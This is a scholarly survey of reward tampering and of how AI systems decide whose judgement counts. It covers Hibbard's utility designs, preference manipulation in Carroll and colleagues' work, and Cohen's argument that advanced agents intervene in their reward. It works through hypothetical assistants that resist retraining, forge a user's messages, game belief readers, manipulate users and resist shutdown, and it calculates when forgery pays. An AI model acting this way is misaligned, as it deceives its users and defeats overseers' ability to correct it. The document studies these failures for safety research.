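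The agent's response to the prospect of retraining depends on how it plans. Claim 8 covers a change-considering agent with a fixed reward function and a predictive model that is private in the same sense as reward functions were in Claim 2. This agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, because a successor that interprets the numbers differently would pursue something else. It could instead accept the new model and adjust the reward function to match. By Claim 9, a change-ignoring agent under the same conditions has no instrumental goal to influence its future model. It will let the engineers retrain it and then, if they have not updated the reward function, start avoiding the filing.

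Hibbard raised a similar worry in his 2015 book. An agent's model is always an approximation, so its designers will want it to keep improving the model and recomputing its utility function from the result. But the agent may calculate that it can score higher on its current utility function by removing these updates. Hibbard's first remedy is to use two systems. The first learns the model but never acts, and simple surrogate programs, each talking to one person, supply its data. The second receives the finished model and acts. This gives the designers some control over the model's quality before the second system uses it, although Hibbard prefers a later design in which the agent also models itself.

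### Reading a belief correctly

Claim 9 rules out one motive for tampering with the model, but belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may otherwise "game" the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The design therefore still relies on the reading assumption, but the designers now have to interpret what the assistant thinks instead of what Alice says.

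Suppose developers train a small network to estimate, from an AI assistant's internal activity, how likely it is that the invoices are filed. The network is accurate in ordinary use. But when the assistant has just read forty pages of filing instructions, its activity resembles the activity that follows actual filing, and the network's estimate is close to 100%. An assistant that optimizes this estimate will keep reading filing instructions. It can do this without holding any false beliefs about the invoices or altering its model of the world or the network.

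Everitt and colleagues argue that if the agent leaves its predictive model alone, the relation between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so the beliefs are interpretable at least in principle. A particular reader may still misinterpret them, especially in states its training never covered. In the Unlock Door experiment, an agent that trained against a tampering detector learned to get past it. That detector judged behaviour rather than beliefs, but a reader of beliefs is in a similar position if the agent learns from its output. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues left it to future experiments to show whether training can reward an agent for having transparent beliefs.

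The agent's model must also represent the fact that its utility depends on. Training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent a fact that no observation could reveal. If Alice is too polite to complain, and her disappointment never affects anything the assistant might see, the assistant's model can predict its observations just as well without a variable for her disappointment. Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the assistant only when it is clear that it has done the job, which gives it an incentive to make the evidence observable.

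*History-based rewards* do not use the agent's internal representation. The reward function receives the full record of actions and observations, so it can depend on exactly what the agent did. By Claim 7, if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. That function rewards the agent for as long as it follows the policy. In the grid world, it would reward only an agent that steps up once, steps right once and then stops.

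Designers who knew the right policy would usually just program it, so the claim shows that a solution exists without giving a useful one. In practice, they would want a function that recognizes success however the agent achieves it. A belief state contains only information that is already in the history, so a history-based function can reward any task that a belief-based one can. The belief state is useful because the agent has already condensed a long record into what matters for its plans. Neither kind of reward stops an agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function can't penalize anything once a new one is in place. Designers would have to combine either kind with a design such as current-reward-function optimization to prevent this.

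### Looking for John Smith

If a reward depends on a person, the designers must also find that person in the agent's model. The agent learns its model from experience, so when the designers write the utility function, they don't know what variables the model will contain. They therefore write a specification of the person and rely on an algorithm to match it to something in the model later. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 "when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". His specification might include his name, address, physical description and images.

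Hibbard makes the locating assumption more openly than most designers do. He leaves out the matching algorithm and assumes that one exists, pointing to research on recognizing people and objects. He acknowledges that the specification may match nothing in the model or more than one thing, and that a match may change as the agent learns. He still expects designers to make good enough assumptions about the physical world.

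If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep exploring until it finds a match. Failing is fairly safe because somebody will probably notice. Exploring could be worse because, until the agent finds John Smith, its utility function can't count harm to him, so it has no reason to avoid harming him while it looks. Hibbard suggests that an agent could learn its first model by pursuing knowledge for its own sake, but an assistant with that aim might open all of Alice's post.

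When a specification matches several variables in the agent's model, the design needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the designers specify "Alice's health", and the model contains her actual health, her medical record and the readings from her fitness tracker. These usually agree, so all three match. The assistant has time either to help her get well, which works half the time and raises all three variables from 0 to 1, or to falsify the record and the tracker readings, which raises only those two. If utility is the average of the three, helping has an expected utility of 0.5 and falsifying has 2/3. If utility is the lowest of the three, helping still has 0.5 but falsifying has 0. Taking the lowest value works here because Alice's actual health is one of the matches. It would fail if the specification also matched the health of a sick woman in a novel, because nothing the assistant did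 could then raise the lowest value.

A wrong match is the most dangerous case because it can go unnoticed. If the algorithm matches "Alice" to the source of messages from her account, the assistant has a definite utility function and an accurate model, but it maximizes its utility by forging messages. It knows that it wrote them, but its utility depends on the messages rather than on Alice herself. Everitt and Hutter's sensor example shows the same problem.

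Hibbard tends to treat errors in the model as a separate and more obvious problem. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard argues that an agent with a model that bad will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. But a model can predict very well and still be wrong about Alice. If every message from her account has so far come from her, a model that uses a single variable for both Alice and her account predicts those messages as well as a model with a separate variable for each.

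Hibbard's preference for short programs even favours the single variable. If separating Alice from her account makes the program 20 bits longer, its prior probability is lower by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Suppose each sign of someone else using the account, such as a message sent while Alice is asleep, is 1,000 times more probable under the longer program. Two such signs favour the longer program by a factor of 1,000,000, slightly too little to offset its lower prior. After the third, it becomes the most probable program. Until then, the assistant computes its utility entirely from the shorter program, however close the two are in probability.

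When the model changes, the algorithm has to match the specification to it again. If the designers described Alice mainly by samples of her emails, her email account may fit the description better than she does. If they described her by photographs and recordings of her voice, the new match will probably be correct, but it will change the assistant's utility function. A change-considering assistant that has been getting utility from the account would have a reason to resist that change, and might avoid evidence that would teach it to distinguish Alice from her account.

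Even a correct and stable match does not determine which of Alice's standards count. If utility depends on how satisfied she is this evening, the assistant can still increase it by persuading her to be satisfied. Hibbard recognized this problem in 2015 and proposed a three-argument utility function, which evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another.

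## Which version of the human counts as unaltered

The three-argument utility function is meant to keep the assistant from gaining by changing Alice. Hibbard described an early version in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* in 2012. He develops the idea in his 2015 book and openly discusses its difficulties.

### Today's people judge tomorrow's world

In Hibbard's two-system design, the first system hands the second a record $h_m$ of everything it has observed and a model $q_m$ of the world, including the people in it. To evaluate a possible future, the second system could proceed as follows:

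1. It takes a possible future record $h'$ of its actions and observations, and works out which histories of the world, $z'$, could lie behind it.
2. In each history, it asks the modelled Alice how much she values her recent experience. She answers with a number from 0 to 1, and the system averages over the answers she might give.
3. It does the same for everyone on a list of people $D$, and averages the results.

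In this version, the Alice who lives in that future answers, so the agent can raise the number she gives by changing her. A cartoon in Hibbard's book shows an agent performing brain surgery on the man it works for so that he rewards it whether or not it helps. Hibbard admits that his 2001 proposal to reinforce AI for signs of happiness in people's faces and voices had the same flaw.

His remedy is to take the judge from an earlier time. The agent runs two copies of the model, one containing Alice as she was at $h_m$ and the other containing the future. It connects them so that the earlier Alice can explore the future through simulated sights and sounds, choosing where to look, before she gives her number. The resulting utility function has three arguments:

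$$u(h_m,h_x,h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h',q_m)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z'))\big)$$

Here $h_m$ is the record the model came from, $h_x$ fixes the time the judges come from, and $h'$ is the future they judge. The term $h_d(z')$ is what person $d$ experiences in history $z'$, and $u_d(h_x)$ is how that person at time $h_x$ would value it. The function $f$ gives more weight to raising a low score than to raising a high one.

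Suppose Alice is the only person on the list and $f$ has no effect. On this scale, she values a day of work at 0.6 and a day of persuasion at 0.2, but once persuaded she would value the day of persuasion at 1. Persuasion therefore scores higher than work if Alice's values this evening are used, but lower if $h_x$ is this morning, because nothing the assistant does today can change what she valued then. The list of people is also fixed at $h_m$, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

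Unlike a frozen scoring formula, the morning's Alice can learn from the simulated evening. If it contains a letter from the tax office accepting scans, she may read it and approve of the scanning. But the agent supplies the program that shows her the future, and that future includes a contented evening Alice who can explain why she has relaxed. The simulation might therefore persuade the morning's Alice as well as inform her.

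Hibbard himself notes that the judges only visualize a future and don't live in it, and that people's values don't satisfy the conditions for a utility function. He also notes that the system needs an intrusive model of everyone, and that it relies on collective judgement, although the Nazis came to power in a democracy and slavery persisted for most of a century under the US constitution. He doesn't prove that the agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but argues that it would not cause human extinction, because almost everybody would give that close to the lowest score. That argument gives little reassurance about a gradual drop in Alice's standards, which she might hardly notice on a tour.

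### Letting the judges grow older

If $h_x$ stayed at its first value forever, the agent would eventually be judging the world by the values of people who died long ago. Hibbard thinks this would be a catastrophe, and asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore relearns people's values periodically. It might also update its list of people, with those already on it deciding by consensus who else counts as human. People who die stay on the list with a score of 0, since otherwise the agent could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die.

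These updates create a problem whether or not the agent plans for them. If it plans as though today's judges will never be replaced, it has a reason to remove the part of its program that replaces them. If it takes the replacements into account, it again has a reason to change people, because the people it changes now will later judge its work.

Hibbard's way out is to let the judges advance and disqualify actions that make them easier to please. The agent looks back at each of its past actions and at what has happened since. People as they were just before the action score those events, and so do people as they were at each later step $n$. Let $\delta_n$ be the later people's score minus the earlier people's. A positive $\delta_n$ means that people have become more generous about the same events. Hibbard offers three possible tests, and the designer has to choose one:

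- No $\delta_n$ may be positive.
- The sum of all the $\delta_n$ may not be positive.
- A weighted sum may not be positive, where the weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that later steps count for more.

An action that fails the chosen test gets the lowest possible score, 0. The invented figures below show how the tests can disagree.

| $\delta_n$ over three steps | No positive value | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
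|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −1, −4 | Fails | −2, passes | 3 − 2 − 12 = −11, passes |
| −4, −1, +3 | Fails | −2, passes | −4 − 2 + 9 = 3, fails |

The weighted test forgives a burst of enthusiasm that wears off, but not a late rise that may last.

All three tests disqualify the day the assistant spends lowering Alice's standards, but they would pass an assistant that made her harder to please. They also disqualify the honest argument about the invoices, because she now gives the same scanning a 10 where she would have given it a 2. They would do this even if she had heard the argument from the tax office. Hibbard describes $\delta_n$ as the increase due to the action, but the formula compares Alice before and after the action, not with and without it.

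Hibbard's proof that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function doesn't cover this design, in which the agent has limited computing power and is part of the world it models. He suggests estimating and trying to minimize the probability that such an agent departs from its designers' intention.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues study the choice of judge in general, without asking how an agent would find the person or read her mind. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a second changing quantity to the usual model. Besides the state of the world $s$, there is the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both:

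$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Every cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, Bob, the user whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, can say beforehand how he would want the AI to treat him afterwards. If some policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state he could reach, the choice is easy. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and a designer has to decide which states' scores count.

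They compare eight ways of deciding which version of the human counts. One of their tests is Bob's case. Another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man named Derek who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does in the examples |
|---|---|---|
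| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even with a single step to plan for |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves Bob alone, but pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves Bob alone, but pushes Derek into poetry |
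| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if she develops just as she would have without the AI | Leaves both alone, and in most examples may do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Leaves Bob alone at first, but pushes Derek into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers select | Depends on their selection |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Leaves both alone, often by doing nothing |

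Bob's case shows why scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment is risky. At first, he gives 10 to each step in which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to a step in which it influences him. Once influenced, he gives 100 to each step of further influence. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing him scores higher over three (100 to 30). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two cognitive states who can't return to the original one after leaving it. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change her if the long-run average reward she can give after the change is higher than the best she could give without it.

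Derek's case suggests that an AI can have a reason to change someone even if it goes by what he wanted at the start. The AI can only satisfy Derek's original ambition by turning him into someone who doesn't share it. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him, because every optimal policy makes him develop differently than he would have without the AI. Their definition includes side effects, so it covers more than the control incentives found with causal influence diagrams.

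Shortening the AI's horizon prevents only some of these problems. A recommender system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait because people click on it now. A longer horizon would let the system take into account that they later lose trust in it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Alice's three cases

The four basic choices of judge are Alice at the start, at each moment, at the end, and as she would have become without the assistant. Counterfactual reward functions use the last as their baseline. To compare the four, suppose the assistant's plan covers three days and "at each moment" means Alice at the start of each day. Persuasion on the first day makes her add 8 points to every later rating. The honest argument raises only her rating of scanning, from 2 to 10, and without it she would not have learned about the tax office's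 rule.

| What the assistant does | Alice at the start | At each moment | At the end | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for three days | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Lowers her standards on day one, then works | 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 | 2 + 14 + 14 = 30 | 10 + 14 + 14 = 38 | 14 |
| Scans for three days, and explains why on day one | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 6 |

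The persuasion and the argument, both attempts to change Alice's mind, score less than ordinary work if the judge is Alice as she was at the start or as she would have been without the assistant. They score more if she judges at each moment or at the end. So every baseline that rules out the persuasion also rules out the argument.

Alice with lowered standards would give three days of ordinary work 14 + 14 + 14 = 42, which is more than the 38 in the persuasion row. Both Alices prefer the work, so there is no normative ambiguity between these two plans. Persuasion wins only because the Alice who scores it is more generous than the Alice who scores the work. Carroll and colleagues confirm that real-time reward can lead an AI away from a policy that every version of the person would choose.

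Alice will also change over ten years regardless of what the assistant does, which raises a further problem. Suppose she now gives 6 points to a year of help with expanding her business, 3 to a year of help with enjoying her free time, and 1 to a year of music lessons. Without the assistant, she would swap her scores for business and free time after five years. After five years of music lessons, she would instead give every year of music a 10.

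| Ten-year plan | Alice at the start | At each moment | At the end | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business throughout | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Business for five years, then free time | 45 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Music throughout | 10 | 55 | 100 | 10 |

The assistant spends a decade expanding a business Alice has stopped caring about if it uses her initial preferences, and makes her a musician if it uses her final ones. The other two baselines favour free time, but if the assistant scores each moment and plans for twelve years instead of ten, music wins by 75 to 72.

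A baseline that allows only the changes Alice would have undergone anyway seems too strict for a tutor or a therapist, since people hire them in order to change. It also assumes that her other influences, such as advertising or her friends, are harmless or at least not the assistant's concern.

### The same numbers with a different story

The figures in the ten-year table would be the same if the subject were online betting instead of music, and five years of exposure would make Alice give every year of betting a 10. Most people would welcome Alice becoming a musician but worry if she became a gambler.

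Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. The actions, probabilities and rewards are the same as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Any rule that uses only these quantities must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, the rule gets one of the two cases wrong.

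Alice's case has such a twin too. Suppose the assistant talks to her for three days and convinces her on the first day that its conversation deserves a 10, without affecting her other ratings. Its scores are then 6, 22, 30 and 6, the same as for the honest argument about scanning.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid judging which influences are acceptable. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, meaning that no reachable version of the person would prefer the AI to have done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD accepts any that can't be improved for one version of her without making things worse for another. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to every Alice. ParetoUD then rejects lowering her standards, since both Alices prefer ordinary work, and accepts the honest argument, which the informed Alice prefers to work. Both answers are right, but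 ParetoUD would also accept the flattering conversation. If Alice would have done the work equally well herself, doing nothing would be worth 18, and ParetoUD would forbid both kinds of change because this morning's Alice would prefer doing nothing to either.

Carroll and colleagues question whether the AI should convert Bob even if he gains more from conspiracy theories than he loses by the conversion. Justifying the conversion this way requires adding up a person's scores over time and comparing scores from different versions of him, and they say philosophers dispute both. The versions could also report their scores strategically. The original Bob might report a loss large enough to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob might report a larger gain, and so on without end.

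Making $\theta$ part of the state of the world doesn't help either. A single reward function can then depend on Bob's state of mind, but someone still has to decide which of his states of mind to use when scoring each event.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

The invoices and the flattery changed Alice's mind in different ways. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) divides changes in people's moral preferences into legitimate ones, which an AI should ideally follow, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that designers need to understand how a change came about. For example, later decisions deserve more weight if they come from better-formed preferences. A direct learner's likelihood would need to make the same distinction between Alice checking with her tax office and Alice giving in to pressure.

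The difficult cases are those in which the assistant uses good mechanisms selectively. Suppose it gives Alice only true arguments, each of which she checks, but chooses the ones that favour the work that is easiest for it. She never hears about the client who insists on paper. The assistant has steered her even though her reasoning is sound at every step.

A related proposal separates what Alice believes from what she wants. On this view, she always wanted only invoices that her tax office would accept, and only her belief about the office changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call this a change of reward function, and suggest that designers could score events as the person would if her beliefs were correct. The scanning would then score well from the start, and the assistant would get no credit for deceiving her. But they doubt that current methods can separate beliefs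 from preferences, moods and biases. The proposal would also leave the ten-year case unresolved, because the musical Alice need not know any relevant fact that the other Alices don't.

Another approach gives every version of Alice some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against freezing preferences, since holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her values at different times. If the later Alice has weight $w$ and the earlier one $1-w$, a day of scanning is worth

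$$(1-w)\times 2 + w \times 10 = 2 + 8w$$

which is more than the 6 for ordinary work if $w$ is above one half. This is a sensible compromise between the two Alices, but a day of the flattering conversation is also worth $2 + 8w$. To treat them differently, the designer would have to give less weight to an Alice produced by flattery, which again requires a view about mechanisms.

Designers could also rely less on Alice's judgement. *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with the values people aspire to, recommends evaluating advice by its results where they are observable, such as whether a business plan produces a business. This works well for the invoices, because the tax office either accepts the scans or rejects them, and flattery doesn't affect the outcome. But somebody has to choose which results to measure. For the ten-year plans, that choice nearly settles the decision, because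 measuring Alice's income would favour the business, while measuring her skill at the piano would favour the lessons.

A more radical objection is that there may be no unaltered Alice to go back to. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a system that adapts to a user helps produce the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. If so, even asking Alice what she thinks of scanned invoices may create an opinion she didn't have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that the more closely an AI follows a user's values, the more the user is likely to trust it and the more it is likely to shape those values. These arguments make it harder to say what "without the assistant" means for someone who has used one for years, but the Alice who checked with her tax office is still different from the Alice who gave in.

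Alice could say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. She might tell the assistant that it may change her mind with facts she can check, but not by wearing her down. The model of Carroll and colleagues can't express this preference directly, because its reward functions don't score the change from one cognitive state to another. They suggest allowing this in future work, which would let Alice welcome music lessons even though she doesn't yet like music. But her rules about influence can change too, as the other user's instructions about unhealthy food did.

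Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can limit an AI to giving help that every version of the person would accept, which may leave it with little to do, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because friends and teachers manage to help people acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

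## Finding the human in a learned world model

Before a program can choose between Alice this morning and Alice this evening, it has to find Alice in its world model. In the designs so far, people specify by hand how to find her, either by labeling a node in a diagram or, as Hibbard proposed, by writing a specification for an algorithm to match. Other researchers have asked whether the program could instead find her through experience or a mathematical definition.

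### A box, a camera and two explanations

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent will tend to learn the wrong answer from experience. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen begins explaining the argument with a thought experiment that sets aside every difficulty about values. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and an agent receives the result as its reward.

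The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. Cohen calls the first hypothesis *distal*, because the box is further from the agent's own computation, and the second *proximal*. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit the agent's past data equally well.

Cohen's agent could run an experiment by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward would then go to 1 whatever the box displays, because of how the designers connected the equipment. This result would refute the hypothesis the designers wanted the agent to hold. Demski's bridge-building system had a related but less serious problem, in that no labelled example could refute the wrong hypothesis.

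The argument has six premises, all about very capable agents:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly confident in the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. Some sequence of actions open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
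6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it can win.

The first four premises lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal hypothesis, and the other two make the result dangerous. An agent trying to keep the number in front of the camera high has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Cohen expects it to keep guarding against smaller and smaller risks, such as a comet, because raising its chance of permanent reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is still an improvement. The energy it used for this would no longer be available for growing food.

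### What the test is worth to Alice's assistant

Alice's assistant can explain its past rewards in the same two ways. Under the *person hypothesis*, its reward is what Alice thinks of the day. Under the *account hypothesis*, its reward is the number that arrives from her account. With the earlier figures, a day of work earns 6 under either hypothesis, while a day of forgery earns 2 under the person hypothesis and 10 under the account hypothesis.

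Let $p$ be the probability the assistant gives the account hypothesis, and let $n$ be the number of days it has left. It can work every day and earn $6n$. Or it can forge a message today, see what reward it gets, and then continue with whichever activity pays. Ignoring the risk of discovery, the test is worth more when

$$10n\,p + (6n-4)(1-p) > 6n, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{1}{n+1}$$

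An assistant with one day left needs to assign the account hypothesis a probability above 50 percent. With 9 days left, the threshold is 10 percent, and with 99 days left, it is 1 percent.

The assistant may not have to forge anything. If Alice means to type 10 but types 1, the assistant gets a reward of 1 for a day she liked. The account hypothesis predicts exactly this reward, while the person hypothesis can explain it only as noise.

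An assistant that has settled on the account hypothesis won't necessarily start forging. With 100 days left, honest work earns a total reward of 600. Forgery earns 10 today and another 990 over the remaining days, unless Alice notices tonight and shuts the assistant down. Forging has the higher expected reward only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 40 percent. Otherwise the assistant does her correspondence and waits for a better opportunity. Cohen likewise expects an agent that can't yet secure its reward to avoid anything that looks bad. Good behaviour from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of which hypothesis it holds.

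### Where the premises might fail

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the task. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis that also includes a planet, a computer and a signal that something could intercept. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says a chess program would take the simpler hypothesis for granted. An email assistant has to understand accounts and computers to do its job, so the account hypothesis adds little to what the assistant already represents.

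Designers could try to make the wrong hypothesis more complicated. One of the interviewers suggests putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But the agent has to receive that message somehow, perhaps through a button press. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number in front of the camera, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data as well as before but is slightly longer. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough complications could make an agent disregard it. Suppose Alice's assistant starts with even odds and favours shorter hypotheses, as Hibbard's agents do. Two complications of ten bits each would cut the odds of the account hypothesis to about one in a million, and the test would then be worthwhile only for an assistant with about a million days ahead of it. A few typing errors could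 undo much of this reduction in the odds.

Cohen has designed an agent that violates premise 2. It keeps a range of plausible hypotheses that fit the past and judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. If Alice's assistant worked this way, it would score work at 6 and forgery at 2 as long as it kept the person hypothesis, and it would have no use for the test.

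A short horizon weakens premise 4, as the one-day case shows. But Cohen warns that an agent maximizing its reward over the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour. He has also proposed shutting the agent in a sealed room with the person who rewards it, and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. This is meant to defeat premise 5, because the agent can't affect the outside world in time to benefit from it. The agent could still manipulate the person in the room, so the arrangement wouldn't protect Alice if she were that person. Cohen regards such manipulation as bad but limited, since it would harm only one person.

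Cohen doubts that other AIs guarding the reward channel would stay loyal. If the guards also want reward, a more capable agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

The ambiguity also affects agents that learn a person's goals by watching her. Such an agent might infer that people act to benefit themselves, or that they act to make human-like actions appear in the machine's records, since every action it has observed has had that effect. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this second explanation from the start. A direct learner's likelihood excludes it only if the program can already identify which events are Alice's choices.

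### Microscopic smiles

A good enough concept of a person might prevent these mistakes. Hibbard's 2001 proposal to reinforce AI for signs of human happiness led to an early dispute about whether machines could learn such concepts reliably. He proposed training simple machines to recognize these signs, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized happiness more accurately than a human, and that this system would not make such an obvious mistake.

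Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, argues that a set of examples doesn't determine a single concept. He retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks. It classified another 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

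He also counts the concepts a system could learn. There are $2^{65536}$ black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and a concept can label each one positive or negative, which gives $2^{2^{65536}}$ concepts. Each labelled image only halves the number that fit, so what a system learns depends mostly on its *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some concepts over others. This count alone proves little about smiles, since it applies equally to cats, which both children and machines learn to recognize.

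His stronger argument is that the boundary of a concept like "smile" depends on people's values. People refuse to count molecular smiley faces as smiles because they don't want an AI to make them, yet someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Some of the values that set such boundaries are not involved in any training example. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, for example, could not teach an AI whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage.

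This objection is weaker when the task is to find Alice, because whether she or a burglar typed a message usually doesn't depend on anyone's values. Values do matter in borderline cases, such as when a program drafted the message and Alice approved it without reading it.

Hibbard's appeal to accuracy also has the same problem as a frozen copy of Alice's judgement. An agent searching for high scores tends to find the mistakes. If a recognizer is wrong about one design in a million, an agent that searches ten million designs can expect to find ten mistakes.

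Even if the recognizer classified every human face as Hibbard would, the AI could still fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce whatever it classified as programmers agreeing.

### Telling an agent from a channel

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from a definition instead of examples. They note that people who draw causal models often just assume where the agents are, and propose what they call the first formal causal definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

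The definition needs a second layer of variables, called *mechanism variables*. An ordinary variable in a causal model, such as today's rating, has a value. Its mechanism variable describes how that value depends on its causes, for instance how Alice turns a day's work into a number. Experimenters change one mechanism and check whether another changes in response.

In a hypothetical test of Alice's correspondence, engineers reverse the rating scale so that 1 is best and 10 is worst, and give everyone time to notice.

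| What might be producing the ratings | Sends after a perfect day, old scale | Sends after a perfect day, new scale | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Her email account | Whatever someone types | Whatever someone types | No |
| A program that always writes "10" | 10 | 10 | No |
| A program that learns to keep the assistant's score high | 10 | 1 | Yes |

The test separates Alice from her account, a distinction the forged message exploits. Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for discovering agents from data and a method for translating between causal models and influence diagrams with several agents. A designer could use these to check which nodes represent someone's decisions.

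The bottom row is a false match. If the assistant leaves a learning program in Alice's account, that program is also an agent by this definition, and so are her secretary and perhaps her whole firm. Designers can use the definition to tell that something is an agent, but they need another way to tell which agent is Alice. The test can also miss her if she never notices that the scale has changed, because she then goes on sending tens and looks like the simple program.

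*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), inspired by this work, criticizes the algorithm for depending on how the model is written. In one example, the algorithm finds an agent only when mechanism variables are included, though the two versions are essentially the same causal model. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities, and it treats agency as all or nothing. The paper instead uses a continuous measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour. This makes it easier to compare Alice with a thermostat, but a well-trained forging program could still score higher than Alice, who sometimes rates the day without thinking about it.

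### Looking for whoever could have prevented the AI

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance*, adds a criterion for which agents matter. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, and helps the humans among them. For each hypothesis about the universe, it goes through these steps:

1. It works out which agents the universe contains.
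2. It counts an agent $H$ as a *precursor* if there is some policy that $H$ could have followed under which the AI's code would never have run.
3. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis. This is a defence against hypotheses in which something hostile is simulating the AI's world.
4. It decides which of the remaining precursors are human, infers what they want and pursues a combination of their utility functions.

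The search for agents relies on a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, developed for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Hypotheses in this theory cover physical states and computations together. A construction called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. Different hypotheses may describe physical states differently, so the AI could still look for Alice as a computation after its picture of physics changed. Hibbard's specifications, by contrast, need a new match whenever the model's variables change.

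To infer what $H$ wants, PreDCA compares its behaviour with that of randomly chosen policies. The weight of a candidate utility function $U$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U \text{ as } H \text{ does})}$$

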